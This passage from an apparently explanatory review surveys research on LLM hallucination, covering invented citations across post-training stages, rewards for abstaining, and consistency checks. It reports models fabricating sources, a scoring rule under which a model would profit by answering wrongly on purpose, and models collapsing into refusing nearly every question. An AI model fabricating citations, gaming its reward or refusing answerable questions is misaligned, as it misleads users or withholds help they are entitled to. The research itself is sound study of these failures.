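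*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* tested how reinforcement learning affects a model's willingness to refuse mathematics problems that have no solution. Standard training cut refusals by more than 80% in some cases. When unsolvable problems made up 10% of the training set, the models largely recovered their ability to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The choice of training problems therefore matters, because a model trained only on problems with answers never practises a case where refusing is right.

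None of these tests covers the central case in the rare-facts explanation, a clear question with an answer the model never learned. Noticing that a question omits the dog's weight is a different skill from noticing that one doesn't know somebody's birthday.

### Naboulsi's study of invented citations

Naboulsi's study of citations tested facts of that kind. It was pre-registered, which means that Naboulsi publicly filed the hypotheses and methods of analysis before collecting any answers. Its 900 questions cover US federal court cases, academic papers and medical research, and fall into three equal groups:

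- **Well-known sources.** The relevant citations exist and are widely indexed.
- **Obscure sources.** The citations exist, but other works have cited them only 2 to 49 times.
- **No source.** No correct citation exists. Naboulsi searched several databases to check this and rejected any question whose invented source resembled a real one.

Twelve checkpoints answered every question: the base, supervised fine-tuned, DPO and final versions of Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. Each question came in four versions. The neutral prompt was the question alone. The others added a request for at least two academic citations, a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, or a request for at least three detailed paragraphs. The last, which didn't mention sources, tested whether models invent more citations merely because they write more.

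This produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. Software looked up each citation in databases, and a language model with web search checked those the software couldn't confirm and many that it had confirmed. An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one invented citation. An answer with no citations counted as honest.

The rise in fabrication from 4.8% to 56.7%, mentioned earlier, is the estimate for questions about obscure sources. Asking for citations raised fabrication from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models but cut it from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models. Asking for a longer answer raised the rate in post-trained models to about 45%, so length explains only a small part of the increase from asking for citations.

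Telling models that uncertainty was acceptable had the opposite effect. These rates combine base and post-trained models:

| Type of question | Neutral prompt | Asked for citations | Told uncertainty is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known sources | 16.2% | 44.9% | 11.4% |
| Obscure sources | 29.4% | 50.9% | 8.2% |
| No source | 55.0% | 60.8% | 13.9% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt cut fabrication by nearly three quarters on obscure sources and by about the same on sources that don't exist, though the effect varied widely between checkpoints. The models could evidently leave out many of their invented citations, but the neutral prompt gave them no particular reason to.

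Fabrication rose about as steeply for well-known sources as for obscure ones, and somewhat less steeply where no source existed. Naboulsi had predicted the steepest rise for obscure sources, where a model can't easily recall the truth but can produce a plausible citation. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi therefore added three more, which raised the chance to 83%, and again found no concentration on obscure sources. If anything, the estimated rise was now slightly smaller for them.

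This result is only weak evidence against the grading explanation, which gave little reason to expect such a concentration. The rates also differ from what one would expect if missing knowledge were the only cause. With the neutral prompt, models invented citations nearly twice as often when no source existed as when the source was obscure. The questions themselves may explain part of that difference. Naboulsi notes that post-trained models sometimes restate the premise of an unanswerable question, and an answer that repeats the name of an invented source might count as fabricated.

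The differences between stages are more reliable than the rates themselves. In a sample that Naboulsi alone labelled by hand, the checking model caught 78% of the invented citations, and 78% of those it flagged were invented. Partway through the study, the checking model also became more likely to label citations as invented, although tests showed no sign that this affected some training stages more than others.

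### More citations, or worse ones?

Base models rarely cite anything. OLMo 2's base model included a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for its final version. A model that cites nothing can't invent a citation, so the study's main measure combines how often a model cites with how often its citations are false. The last column below separates the two. It is calculated from Naboulsi's published counts and covers only answers that contain a citation.

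| Checkpoint | Answers with a citation | Answers with an invented citation | Share of citing answers with an invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B, base | 5% | 3% | 62% |
| OLMo 2 13B, supervised fine-tuning | 55% | 34% | 62% |
| OLMo 2 13B, DPO | 76% | 49% | 64% |
| OLMo 2 13B, final | 76% | 49% | 63% |
| Tülu 3 8B, base | 21% | 9% | 44% |
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 62% | 36% | 57% |
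| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 80% | 51% | 63% |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 80% | 53% | 65% |
| Tülu 3 70B, base | 19% | 9% | 48% |
| Tülu 3 70B, supervised fine-tuning | 67% | 29% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | 84% | 41% | 48% |
| Tülu 3 70B, final | 84% | 41% | 48% |

For OLMo 2 and the larger Tülu model, nearly all the increase in fabrication comes from citing more often. When these models cited, they included an invented source about as often after post-training as before. For the smaller Tülu model, the share of citing answers with an invented source did rise. But even if that share had stayed at 44%, its overall fabrication rate would have risen from 9% to about 35%, a rise roughly three fifths as large as the actual one. Its final version also put more citations in each citing answer than its base model did, so each answer had more chances to include a false one.

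Post-training mainly raised something like the attempt rate discussed earlier. The comparison is imperfect, because the few base-model answers with citations may have come from easier questions or different prompts. But it rules out a simple interpretation of the headline figures, in which base models avoid answering when they are likely to be wrong and post-training makes them dishonest.

When the prompt asked for citations, the base models' fabrication rate fell to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped citing. A base model continues text, and it can continue a question and a request for two citations with something other than an answer. Naboulsi describes the low rate as partly a failure to follow the instruction. One of the added checkpoints, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved more like a post-trained model, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for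 citations. Naboulsi doesn't know why. The model's pretraining text may have contained many instructions with answers, which would have taught it to follow instructions before post-training.

Instruction-following could explain much of the study's main result. The longer-answer prompt doesn't rule this out, as Naboulsi acknowledges, because it is also an instruction, which the models followed by writing more.

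The same Tülu 3 models that became more willing to abstain in *AbstentionBench* invented far more citations here. Whether post-training increases hallucination therefore depends on the task. Post-training corrects many of the errors base models make when answering questions, but it also teaches models to give detailed answers with sources, which contain more claims that can be false.

### What each stage contributed

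In all three model families, supervised fine-tuning accounted for 60–68% of the total increase in fabrication, and DPO for nearly all the rest. The final stage changed the rate by less than two percentage points in each family and lowered it slightly in OLMo 2.

In Tülu 3, only the final stage uses right-or-wrong scores from an automatic checker. If those scores had directly taught these models to invent citations, the jump in invented citations should have come in that stage.

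This evidence is limited because Tülu 3's reinforcement learning used mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check, not requests for sources. It tests whether rewarding guesses on one type of question encourages guessing on others, and here the rewards had little effect of that kind. Longer training, or training on a wider range of questions, might have a larger effect.

The increase during DPO fits a preference for answers that look well supported. Naboulsi's simple preference model favoured post-trained answers because they contained more citations. When both answers had the same number, it chose the post-trained one only 51.6% of the time, and most of these pairs were ties. A person or reward model that counts sources without checking them would encourage fabrication in the same way. But the study doesn't show that Tülu 3's preference data had this bias. Binary grading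 of each citation would, if anything, discourage fabrication, because an invented source would get no credit.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Imitation can teach a model to state facts it hasn't learned. Suppose an example answer gives the birthday of someone who never appeared in the pretraining text. The writer knew the date or looked it up, but the model can't do either. It can lower its loss by memorising that date, but it may also learn to answer birthday questions in general with a confident date.

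*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than ones consistent with its existing knowledge, and as it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly. The paper concludes that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it more efficiently.

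The experiment mainly tested how well a model could still use its earlier knowledge, so part of the effect may be a wider knowledge gap rather than a greater willingness to guess. Zucchet and colleagues found evidence of this kind of knowledge loss in small models trained on invented biographies. When they fine-tuned the models on new people, the models quickly got worse at recalling facts about the people from pretraining and only slowly learned about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data only partly prevented the loss.

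Later work suggests that fine-tuning also changes how models guess. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), earlier researchers found that when fine-tuned models don't know an answer, they imitate the answers they saw during fine-tuning for examples they didn't know. Others found that after a model learns new facts, it assigns more probability to the answers from those facts, even in irrelevant contexts. Some researchers have tried to reduce hallucination by fine-tuning only on facts the model already knows.

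If models imitate the answers given to unfamiliar examples, answers with specific dates would teach a model to guess, while "I don't know" would teach it to abstain. In either case, the model would learn the behavior through cross-entropy loss, without any score for its own answers.

This mechanism also connects supervised fine-tuning to the rare-facts explanation. A model is less likely to have learned a fact that appeared once or never in its pretraining text, so fine-tuning on answers with rarer facts more often trains the model to state something it hasn't learned.

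Fine-tuning on example answers with real references could explain some of Naboulsi's results, because it would teach a model to provide references in general, including on subjects where it knows none. Nobody seems to have tested this on those checkpoints. Researchers could test it by removing every example whose references the base model can't reproduce, repeating the fine-tuning, and counting the invented citations again.

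### From post-training to grading

These comparisons show that post-training can greatly increase some kinds of hallucination, but they don't show that grading caused the increase. In Naboulsi's study, most of the increase came from a stage that doesn't grade the model's answers. The large drops in abstention among reasoning models also followed supervised fine-tuning, although the rewards used to train their teacher model may have contributed.

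Grading could still influence hallucination indirectly if developers choose the example answers by comparing benchmark scores. Hallucination would then increase during supervised fine-tuning, even though binary grading had helped cause the increase. Checkpoints of the released model can't reveal this influence, because its fine-tuning used only the examples the developer kept.

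## Training experiments that change the reward for abstaining

Training copies of one model on the same questions and changing only the score for abstaining is a cleaner test than comparing released checkpoints. Several groups have done this with reinforcement learning, mostly on open-weight models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

Their rewards look different, but each implies a confidence threshold above which answering pays, as in the earlier arithmetic of penalties. If a correct answer earns C, an abstention A and a wrong answer W, this threshold is:

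break-even confidence = (A − W)/(C − W)

Binary grading rewards only correct answers, so abstaining (A) earns the same as a wrong answer (W) and the break-even confidence is zero. The experiments compare this reward with others that give some credit for abstaining. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cautions that break-even thresholds describe an ideal model. A real model may misjudge its chance of being correct or learn the rule imperfectly.

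### The same model under two rewards

*TruthRL* is the closest to a controlled test of the grading argument. It trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both already post-trained, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. The two rewards were:

correct-only reward = 1 if correct, −1 otherwise

three-way reward = 1 if correct, 0 for an abstention, −1 if wrong

GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so scores of 1 and −1 have the same effect as 1 and 0. The table gives averages over CRAG and three question sets that the models did not train on. In half of the tests, the models also received retrieved documents.

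| Model | Wrong: before | Wrong: correct-only | Wrong: three-way | Correct: before | Correct: correct-only | Correct: three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 53.1% | 63.3% | 20.5% | 32.1% | 36.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen, no documents | 61.4% | 70.6% | 12.9% | 22.7% | 28.6% | 18.6% |
| Llama, documents | 54.1% | 47.7% | 18.8% | 37.7% | 52.2% | 44.4% |
| Qwen, documents | 46.5% | 50.1% | 14.6% | 38.6% | 47.9% | 37.6% |

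The correct-only reward raised accuracy in all four cases, but it also raised the error rate in three of them, by about 4 to 10 percentage points. Both rates could rise because the model stopped abstaining. Without documents, Llama abstained on 14.8% of questions before training and on none afterwards. Accuracy rose by only 4.6 points, so the error rate rose by the other 10.2. With documents, Llama had abstained less often before training and its accuracy rose by 14.5 points, so its error rate fell.

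This kind of loss cannot occur in a model that never abstains. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model to answer every question. Rewarding only correct answers cut the error rate from 60.3% to 37.0% on questions like those in the training set, while the average error rate on six other question sets stayed at about 46%. The paper's abstract says that such rewards often increase wrong answers in other domains, but these averages show no increase, although calibration did worsen on the six sets.

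The difference between the two rewards in *TruthRL* is much larger than the change from the starting point. Depending on the case, the correct-only models gave 29 to 58 more wrong answers per 100 questions than the three-way models. This is good evidence for the weaker claim, that a reward with no credit for abstaining keeps errors from falling. There is also evidence for the stronger claim, but it depends on how often the model abstained before training.

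The same study also trained models to imitate correct answers. Without documents, this raised Llama's error rate to 75.2%, more than the correct-only reward did, and lowered its accuracy to 24.8%. This version never abstained either, although it received no reward for guessing.

### Varying the credit in steps

If the reward works as the arithmetic predicts, raising the reward for abstaining slightly should make the model first withhold the answers least likely to be correct. *TruthRL* tested several values of this reward on CRAG. The table shows the results for Llama with retrieved documents. A correct answer always earned 1 and a wrong one −1.

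| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (correct-only) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to −0.5 replaced 12.6 points of wrong answers and 2.6 points of correct ones with abstentions. About 17% of the abandoned answers were right, which fits a break-even confidence of 25%. In the last step, about 63% were right, which fits a model that has begun to abandon answers with a 50–75% chance of being right. The middle step fits less well, because only 13% were right. These figures are rough because they are net differences between separately trained models. Still, the models did not simply become more reluctant to answer everything.

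In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar series of experiments on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions. They also gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and told the models to answer only if certain.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Qwen3 4B: correct | Qwen3 4B: wrong | Qwen3 4B: abstained | Granite 2B: correct | Granite 2B: wrong | Granite 2B: abstained |
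|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model never gains by abstaining when the reward for it is −0.5. For these questions, that reward is effectively another correct-only reward. Both models stopped abstaining under it, and Qwen's errors rose from 27.3% to 39.3%.

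Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce errors without severely harming accuracy, but their results only partly support this. With a reward of zero, Qwen made as many errors as before training, and its accuracy fell by about ten percentage points. With a reward of 0.3, its correct and wrong answers fell by about the same amount. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each of these rates could easily be off by nine or ten points.

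### Two scores can be enough

The fault in binary grading is that it counts an abstention as a failure, not that it has only two scores. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* used a reward that also had two scores but put abstentions on the other side:

reward = 0 if the response contradicts retrieved documents, 1 otherwise

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the same reward as a correct answer. The study trained Qwen3-8B on real users' requests and tested it on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and on GPQA, the science exam mentioned earlier. It ran each test twice, once allowing abstentions and once requiring the model's best guess. The second run measures the knowledge gap, so we can also calculate the attempt rate.

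| Test | Knowledge gap | Attempt rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 79.8% | 89% | 71.2% |
| PopQA, after training | 79.4% | 34% | 26.8% |
| GPQA, before training | 51.8% | 97% | 50.0% |
| GPQA, after training | 51.2% | 55% | 28.3% |

The model made fewer errors almost entirely because it attempted fewer answers, and its factual knowledge stayed about the same. After training, it abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, from about 20% to 18% on PopQA. In biographies, where it could leave out doubtful details, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (from 8.8 to 8.6).

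Under this reward the break-even confidence is 100%, so a model that only maximized its score would always abstain. A penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented this. GRPO probably helped too, because it doesn't push the model towards abstaining on questions it answers correctly in every sample. When the penalty was too weak, the model produced very short, uninformative responses. The researchers also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, so the small loss of other skills is partly due to how they chose the checkpoint.

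The study did not include a version rewarded only for correct answers for comparison. Another version used a different language model's rating of overall quality as the reward, and its share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. This fits the idea that preferences for detailed answers can encourage falsehoods.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* also kept two scores, and changed the training data instead of the scoring rule. Its reward was:

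reward = 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem or a refusal of an unsolvable one, 0 otherwise

On solvable problems, refusing scored no better than a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set of unsolvable word problems before training and 8% after training on solvable problems alone. It refused 85% of them when unsolvable problems made up 10% of the training set. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%, and accuracy fell by at most ten points across the models and mathematics tests.

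### The cost in correct answers

If Ackermann and Emanuilov are right, new abstentions should replace equal shares of correct and wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* provides a good test, because it trained separate models with a range of penalties λ for wrong answers:

reward = 1 if correct, 0 for an abstention, −λ if wrong

When λ is zero, this is the correct-only reward. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition mathematics and for Qwen3-1.7B on the medical questions that Jha and colleagues also used.

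| Penalty λ | Break-even confidence | Mathematics: correct | Mathematics: wrong | Mathematics: abstained | Medicine: correct | Medicine: wrong | Medicine: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 31.9% | 21.9% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% | 78.9% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 6.3% | 0.9% | 92.8% |

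In mathematics, a penalty of 1 removed 45% of the wrong answers and only 1% of the correct ones. In medicine, it removed 56% of the wrong answers but also 36% of the correct ones. Both results suggest that the models could partly tell when they were wrong, though the medical model did so less reliably.

On PopQA, training removed 62% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers and about 12% of its correct ones, so training a model to abstain on factual recall does not always lose so many correct answers. The loss may be larger on multiple-choice questions because partial knowledge can raise the chance of picking the right option without making it high, which leaves many answers close to the break-even point. On PopQA, as with birthdays, a blind guess is rarely right, so abstaining should lose few correct answers. However, the models also differed in size and reward, and no study has compared the two kinds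 of question with everything else fixed.

The downside also depends on how a model learned to abstain. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces sometimes. On open-ended mathematics, Granite 2B answered "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training. When trained with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it never learned to abstain. Its errors still fell from 54% to 34% because it solved more problems.

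Jha and colleagues therefore first trained Granite to imitate examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". Because the replacements were random, the examples taught the model to abstain but not which problems to abstain on. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, this version was right on 35% of the problems, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%. Per 100 problems, it gave 8 fewer wrong answers and 31 fewer correct answers than the version that skipped the imitation stage.

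### Models that abstain too much

Granite abstained on every medical question once the reward for abstaining reached 0.3. The medical model in *Honesty over Accuracy* abstained on 99.6% of questions when the penalty for a wrong answer was 10. With that penalty, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is more than 91% likely to be right. None of the medical models was right that often, even on the questions it chose to answer. For a model this weak, abstaining on nearly every question may be close to the best policy under the stated reward.

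In other cases, the collapse comes from the training process. *KARL* found that a fixed three-way reward can push a model towards abstaining on everything. Once every response in a group is an abstention, GRPO provides no training signal, so the model keeps abstaining. *KARL* instead first trains the model to find out what it can answer, then adjusts its abstentions in a second stage.

A poor grader can cause the same problem. When *TruthRL* replaced its language-model grader with a rule-based program, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. Such a program can reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, which makes answering look riskier than it is.

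Excessive caution can also be temporary. In logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, one model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles about a quarter of the way through training. By the end, it abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles but still on more than 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything and did not recover.

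Another remedy varies the credit for abstaining by question. *To Answer or to Abstain* first estimates how often a model that does not abstain gets each training question right. The basic reward for refusing is 1 minus that probability, so refusing earns about 0.9 on a question the model gets right 10% of the time and 0.2 on one it gets right 80% of the time. A further deduction, which changes during training, discourages all refusals. These rewards require an estimate for every training question, and the estimates can go out of date as the model improves.

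### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

A model can also answer every question and say how confident it is. Damani and colleagues added a calibration score to the correct-only reward. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence that the model states, then:

reward = z − (q − z)²

The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states q = p, where the reward equals p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability.

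Not every calibration score has this property. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average. A wrong answer stated with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would gain by giving wrong answers on purpose.

After training on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the model was 62.1% accurate with the calibration term and 63.0% accurate without it. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points with the term and 37 without it. On the other question sets, this gap was 40 points for the base model, 46 after correct-only training and 21 with the calibration term. Asking the correct-only model to analyse its own uncertainty helped only a little, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

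This method lowers the error rate only if low-confidence answers become abstentions. *Honesty over Accuracy* did this on its mathematics problems by discarding answers below the break-even confidence. At a threshold of 50%, this worked nearly as well as training a model to abstain. At 91%, both approaches had just under 3% wrong answers, but the confidence method had only 42.7% correct answers, compared with 62.9% for the trained model.

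A model that states its confidence can be used at any threshold. Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics are meant to offer the same flexibility by stating the penalty in the question. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained a single model on prompts with penalties from 0 to 10. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty by only 8 percentage points, whereas the rates of separately trained models differed by 34 points. The single model behaved much like one trained with the average penalty, 3.6, which is the behaviour the reward would favour if the model ignored the penalty in the prompt. Open rubrics may therefore need better training methods before they produce the behaviour Kalai and colleagues want.

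### Whether the habit spreads

Binary rewards can do little to encourage models to guess birthdays unless models learn to answer on questions where guessing is rewarded more often and then generalize this to other questions. Two of these experiments suggest that they do.

The models in *TruthRL* were trained only on CRAG, but their behavior also changed on MuSiQue, a harder set of questions that require several steps. In tests without documents, Llama abstained on about 25% of MuSiQue questions before training and got 64.7% wrong. The correct-only version never abstained and got 83.6% wrong. The three-way version abstained on about 76% and got 16.0% wrong.

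The effects of training can also spread from one subject to another. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, training on solvable mathematics problems made all four models less likely to refuse factual questions that have no answer, such as where all aliens are located. When the training included unsolvable problems, Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of the unanswerable factual questions, compared with 1% after standard training. But the paper tested answerable questions only in mathematics, so the model may also have begun to refuse factual questions it could answer. Such effects evidently don't always spread, since the final stage of Tülu 3's post-training also rewarded correct mathematics but hardly changed how often the models invented citations.

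Learned caution does not transfer perfectly either. The medical model with a penalty of 1 abstained on 46% of short questions, the format it was trained on, but on only 24% of longer questions describing a patient. Because it answered more of the longer questions, its error rate rose from 22% to 33%. With no penalty, the model had not been trained on the longer format either, but its accuracy was about the same on both sets.

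### From a remedy to a cause

Rewarding abstention can reduce errors even if rewards for guessing didn't cause them. In *TruthRL*, Llama without documents answered 53.1% of questions incorrectly before training with either reward. Training with the correct-only reward raised that rate by 10 points, while training with the three-way reward lowered it by 33. Most of the difference between the two trained versions therefore came from removing errors that Llama already made. Rewards for guessing in Llama's earlier post-training may have produced those errors, but imitation or pretraining could also have done so.

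These experiments show that the training reward for abstaining has a large effect on errors, but they don't test the influence of leaderboards. Most of them also used prompts that included an instruction that "I don't know" was an acceptable answer. Users seldom include this instruction, so the same models might abstain less in ordinary conversation.

The effect may be smaller in more capable models. With Llama 3.3 70B, *TruthRL* reduced the average error rate from 28.6% to 21.0%, a much smaller drop than in the 8B model, though from a lower starting point. It reports no results for a 70B model trained with the correct-only reward, so how much that reward would harm a larger model is unknown.

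None of these studies counted how often the facts in its test questions appeared in the pretraining text, so the errors that training removed could involve rare facts, common facts that the model recalled badly, or mistakes in reasoning. Researchers could separate these using the invented biographies from Miao and Kearns. They could train a model on biographies with a known singleton rate, train one copy of it further with each reward, and measure how the attempt rate changes for facts the model saw many times, once, or never.

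## Tests on finished models: stated penalties, consistency checks and internal signals

Researchers can also leave a finished model unchanged and estimate how many of its errors it could have avoided with the knowledge it already has. They do this by changing the prompt, comparing several answers to the same question, or examining the network's internal activity.

### Asking each question twice

For their Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The first answer counted if they were, and otherwise the response was scored as an abstention.

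The check catches guesses because a model rarely makes the same guess twice. Two blind guesses at a birthday match only once in 365 tries. But if a model gives the same wrong date 90% of the time, both answers will be that date 81% of the time, and the error will pass the check. The check also withholds some correct answers. If a model gives the right date 60% of the time and its errors are scattered, both answers will be right only 36% of the time.

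The paper gives each model's accuracy and its net score, which deducts one point for every wrong answer. When the question doesn't mention scoring (a closed rubric), both figures describe the same set of answers, so accuracy minus net score is the error rate. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.49 and a net score of 0.05, so it got 44% of the questions wrong. The table gives the error rates for all four models. Each rate could be off by about one percentage point because the published scores are rounded.

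| Model | Correct: alone | Correct: with check | Wrong: alone | Wrong: with check | Abstained: alone | Abstained: with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% | 1% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% | 7% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% | 33% | 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors made by Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and a third of Claude's. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer correct ones. The check therefore improves GPT-5's score whenever the penalty for an error is more than about a quarter of a point. For Gemini, which lost the most correct answers relative to the errors it avoided, the penalty has to be about half a point.

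In a separate run, the researchers told the models to make their best guess and never abstain. This gives a rough measure of the knowledge gap, which was 29% for Gemini, 50% for GPT-5, 51% for Grok and 54% for Claude. Dividing the error rates by these gaps gives attempt rates of about 97%, 88%, 92% and 56%, respectively. With the check, all four attempt rates fell to between 28% and 37%. The check can only keep or withhold the first answer, so it adds no knowledge, and the whole reduction in errors comes from fewer attempts.

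Claude probably gained less because it had already abstained on a third of the questions. Its remaining errors may have been ones it tended to repeat. Abstaining also made it look less knowledgeable than it was. Its accuracy was 12 points below GPT-5's on ordinary questions, but only 4 points below when both models had to guess.

### Stating what an error costs

The same study tested whether models abstain more appropriately when the question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. The instructions offered partial credit for abstaining, and half a point for abstaining is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. The table compares net scores at that penalty, where a model that always abstains scores zero.

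| Model | Neither | Penalty stated | Consistency check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, Grok most of all. For Gemini and GPT-5, the consistency check worked better than stating the penalty, even though nothing in the question indicated that errors mattered. The models could evidently use their own uncertainty better than they did when given only the scoring rule.

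The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. At a penalty of 9, more than a tenth were wrong. The models may have overestimated their chances of being right, or they may not have applied the rule consistently. *Honesty over Accuracy* found a similar weakness in a small model trained on several penalties at once, which behaved almost the same whatever the stated penalty.

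Kalai and colleagues use this study mainly to argue for open rubrics. The check lowered accuracy in all four models under closed rubrics, so developers who compare accuracy have a reason to reject it. But it raised the score at every penalty, including zero, when the rubrics were open.

Two details complicate this comparison. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining is never worthwhile, the researchers replaced the check with a method in which the model picks the better of its two answers. At a penalty of 1, the check also raised every model's score when the question did not mention the penalty. The results therefore support penalising errors at least as much as they support telling the model about the penalty.

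These results also show that models could avoid many of their errors, but not that accuracy-based grading is the reason they don't. The check requires two answers and a comparison, so it takes more than twice as much computation as answering once, and a developer might reject it for that reason alone. The zero-penalty result suggests that the extra computation does matter. In that test, picking the better of two answers raised accuracy by one or two points in all four models. Accuracy leaderboards already reward this method, yet the models don't use it by default.

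### A default of declining to answer

While consistency checks infer uncertainty from a model's answers, other researchers look for it inside the network, before the model has written anything. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an internal mechanism of this kind in the company's own model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) and traced how some strengthen or suppress others.

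Researchers found that a language model has a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks it a question. If the question concerns something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this default and the model answers. The name "Michael Batkin" doesn't trigger them, so the model declines to say which sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

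According to Anthropic, the same switch can fail without any interference when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The familiar name suppresses the default, and the model then produces a plausible answer. For example, when asked for a paper written by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he had not written.

If a familiar name often triggers an answer even when the model has not learned the particular fact, errors should be most common on obscure details about well-known people. The model would lack a famous person's birthday because the date was rare in its training data, and would give a date anyway because the switch misfired. Explaining that answer does not require a scoring rule, although a different rule might have trained a more selective switch.

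This evidence comes from a few prompts to one model. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for similar mechanisms in ten open-weight models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions, each containing both answerable and unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions in one set have no definitive answer, those in another come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and those in the third need several documents, one of which is missing.

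Before a language model writes a word, it gives every possible next word or part of a word a score. The researchers compared the highest-scoring opening of an abstention, such as "Unsure", with the highest-scoring opening of any other reply:

margin = best score for starting an answer − best score for starting an abstention

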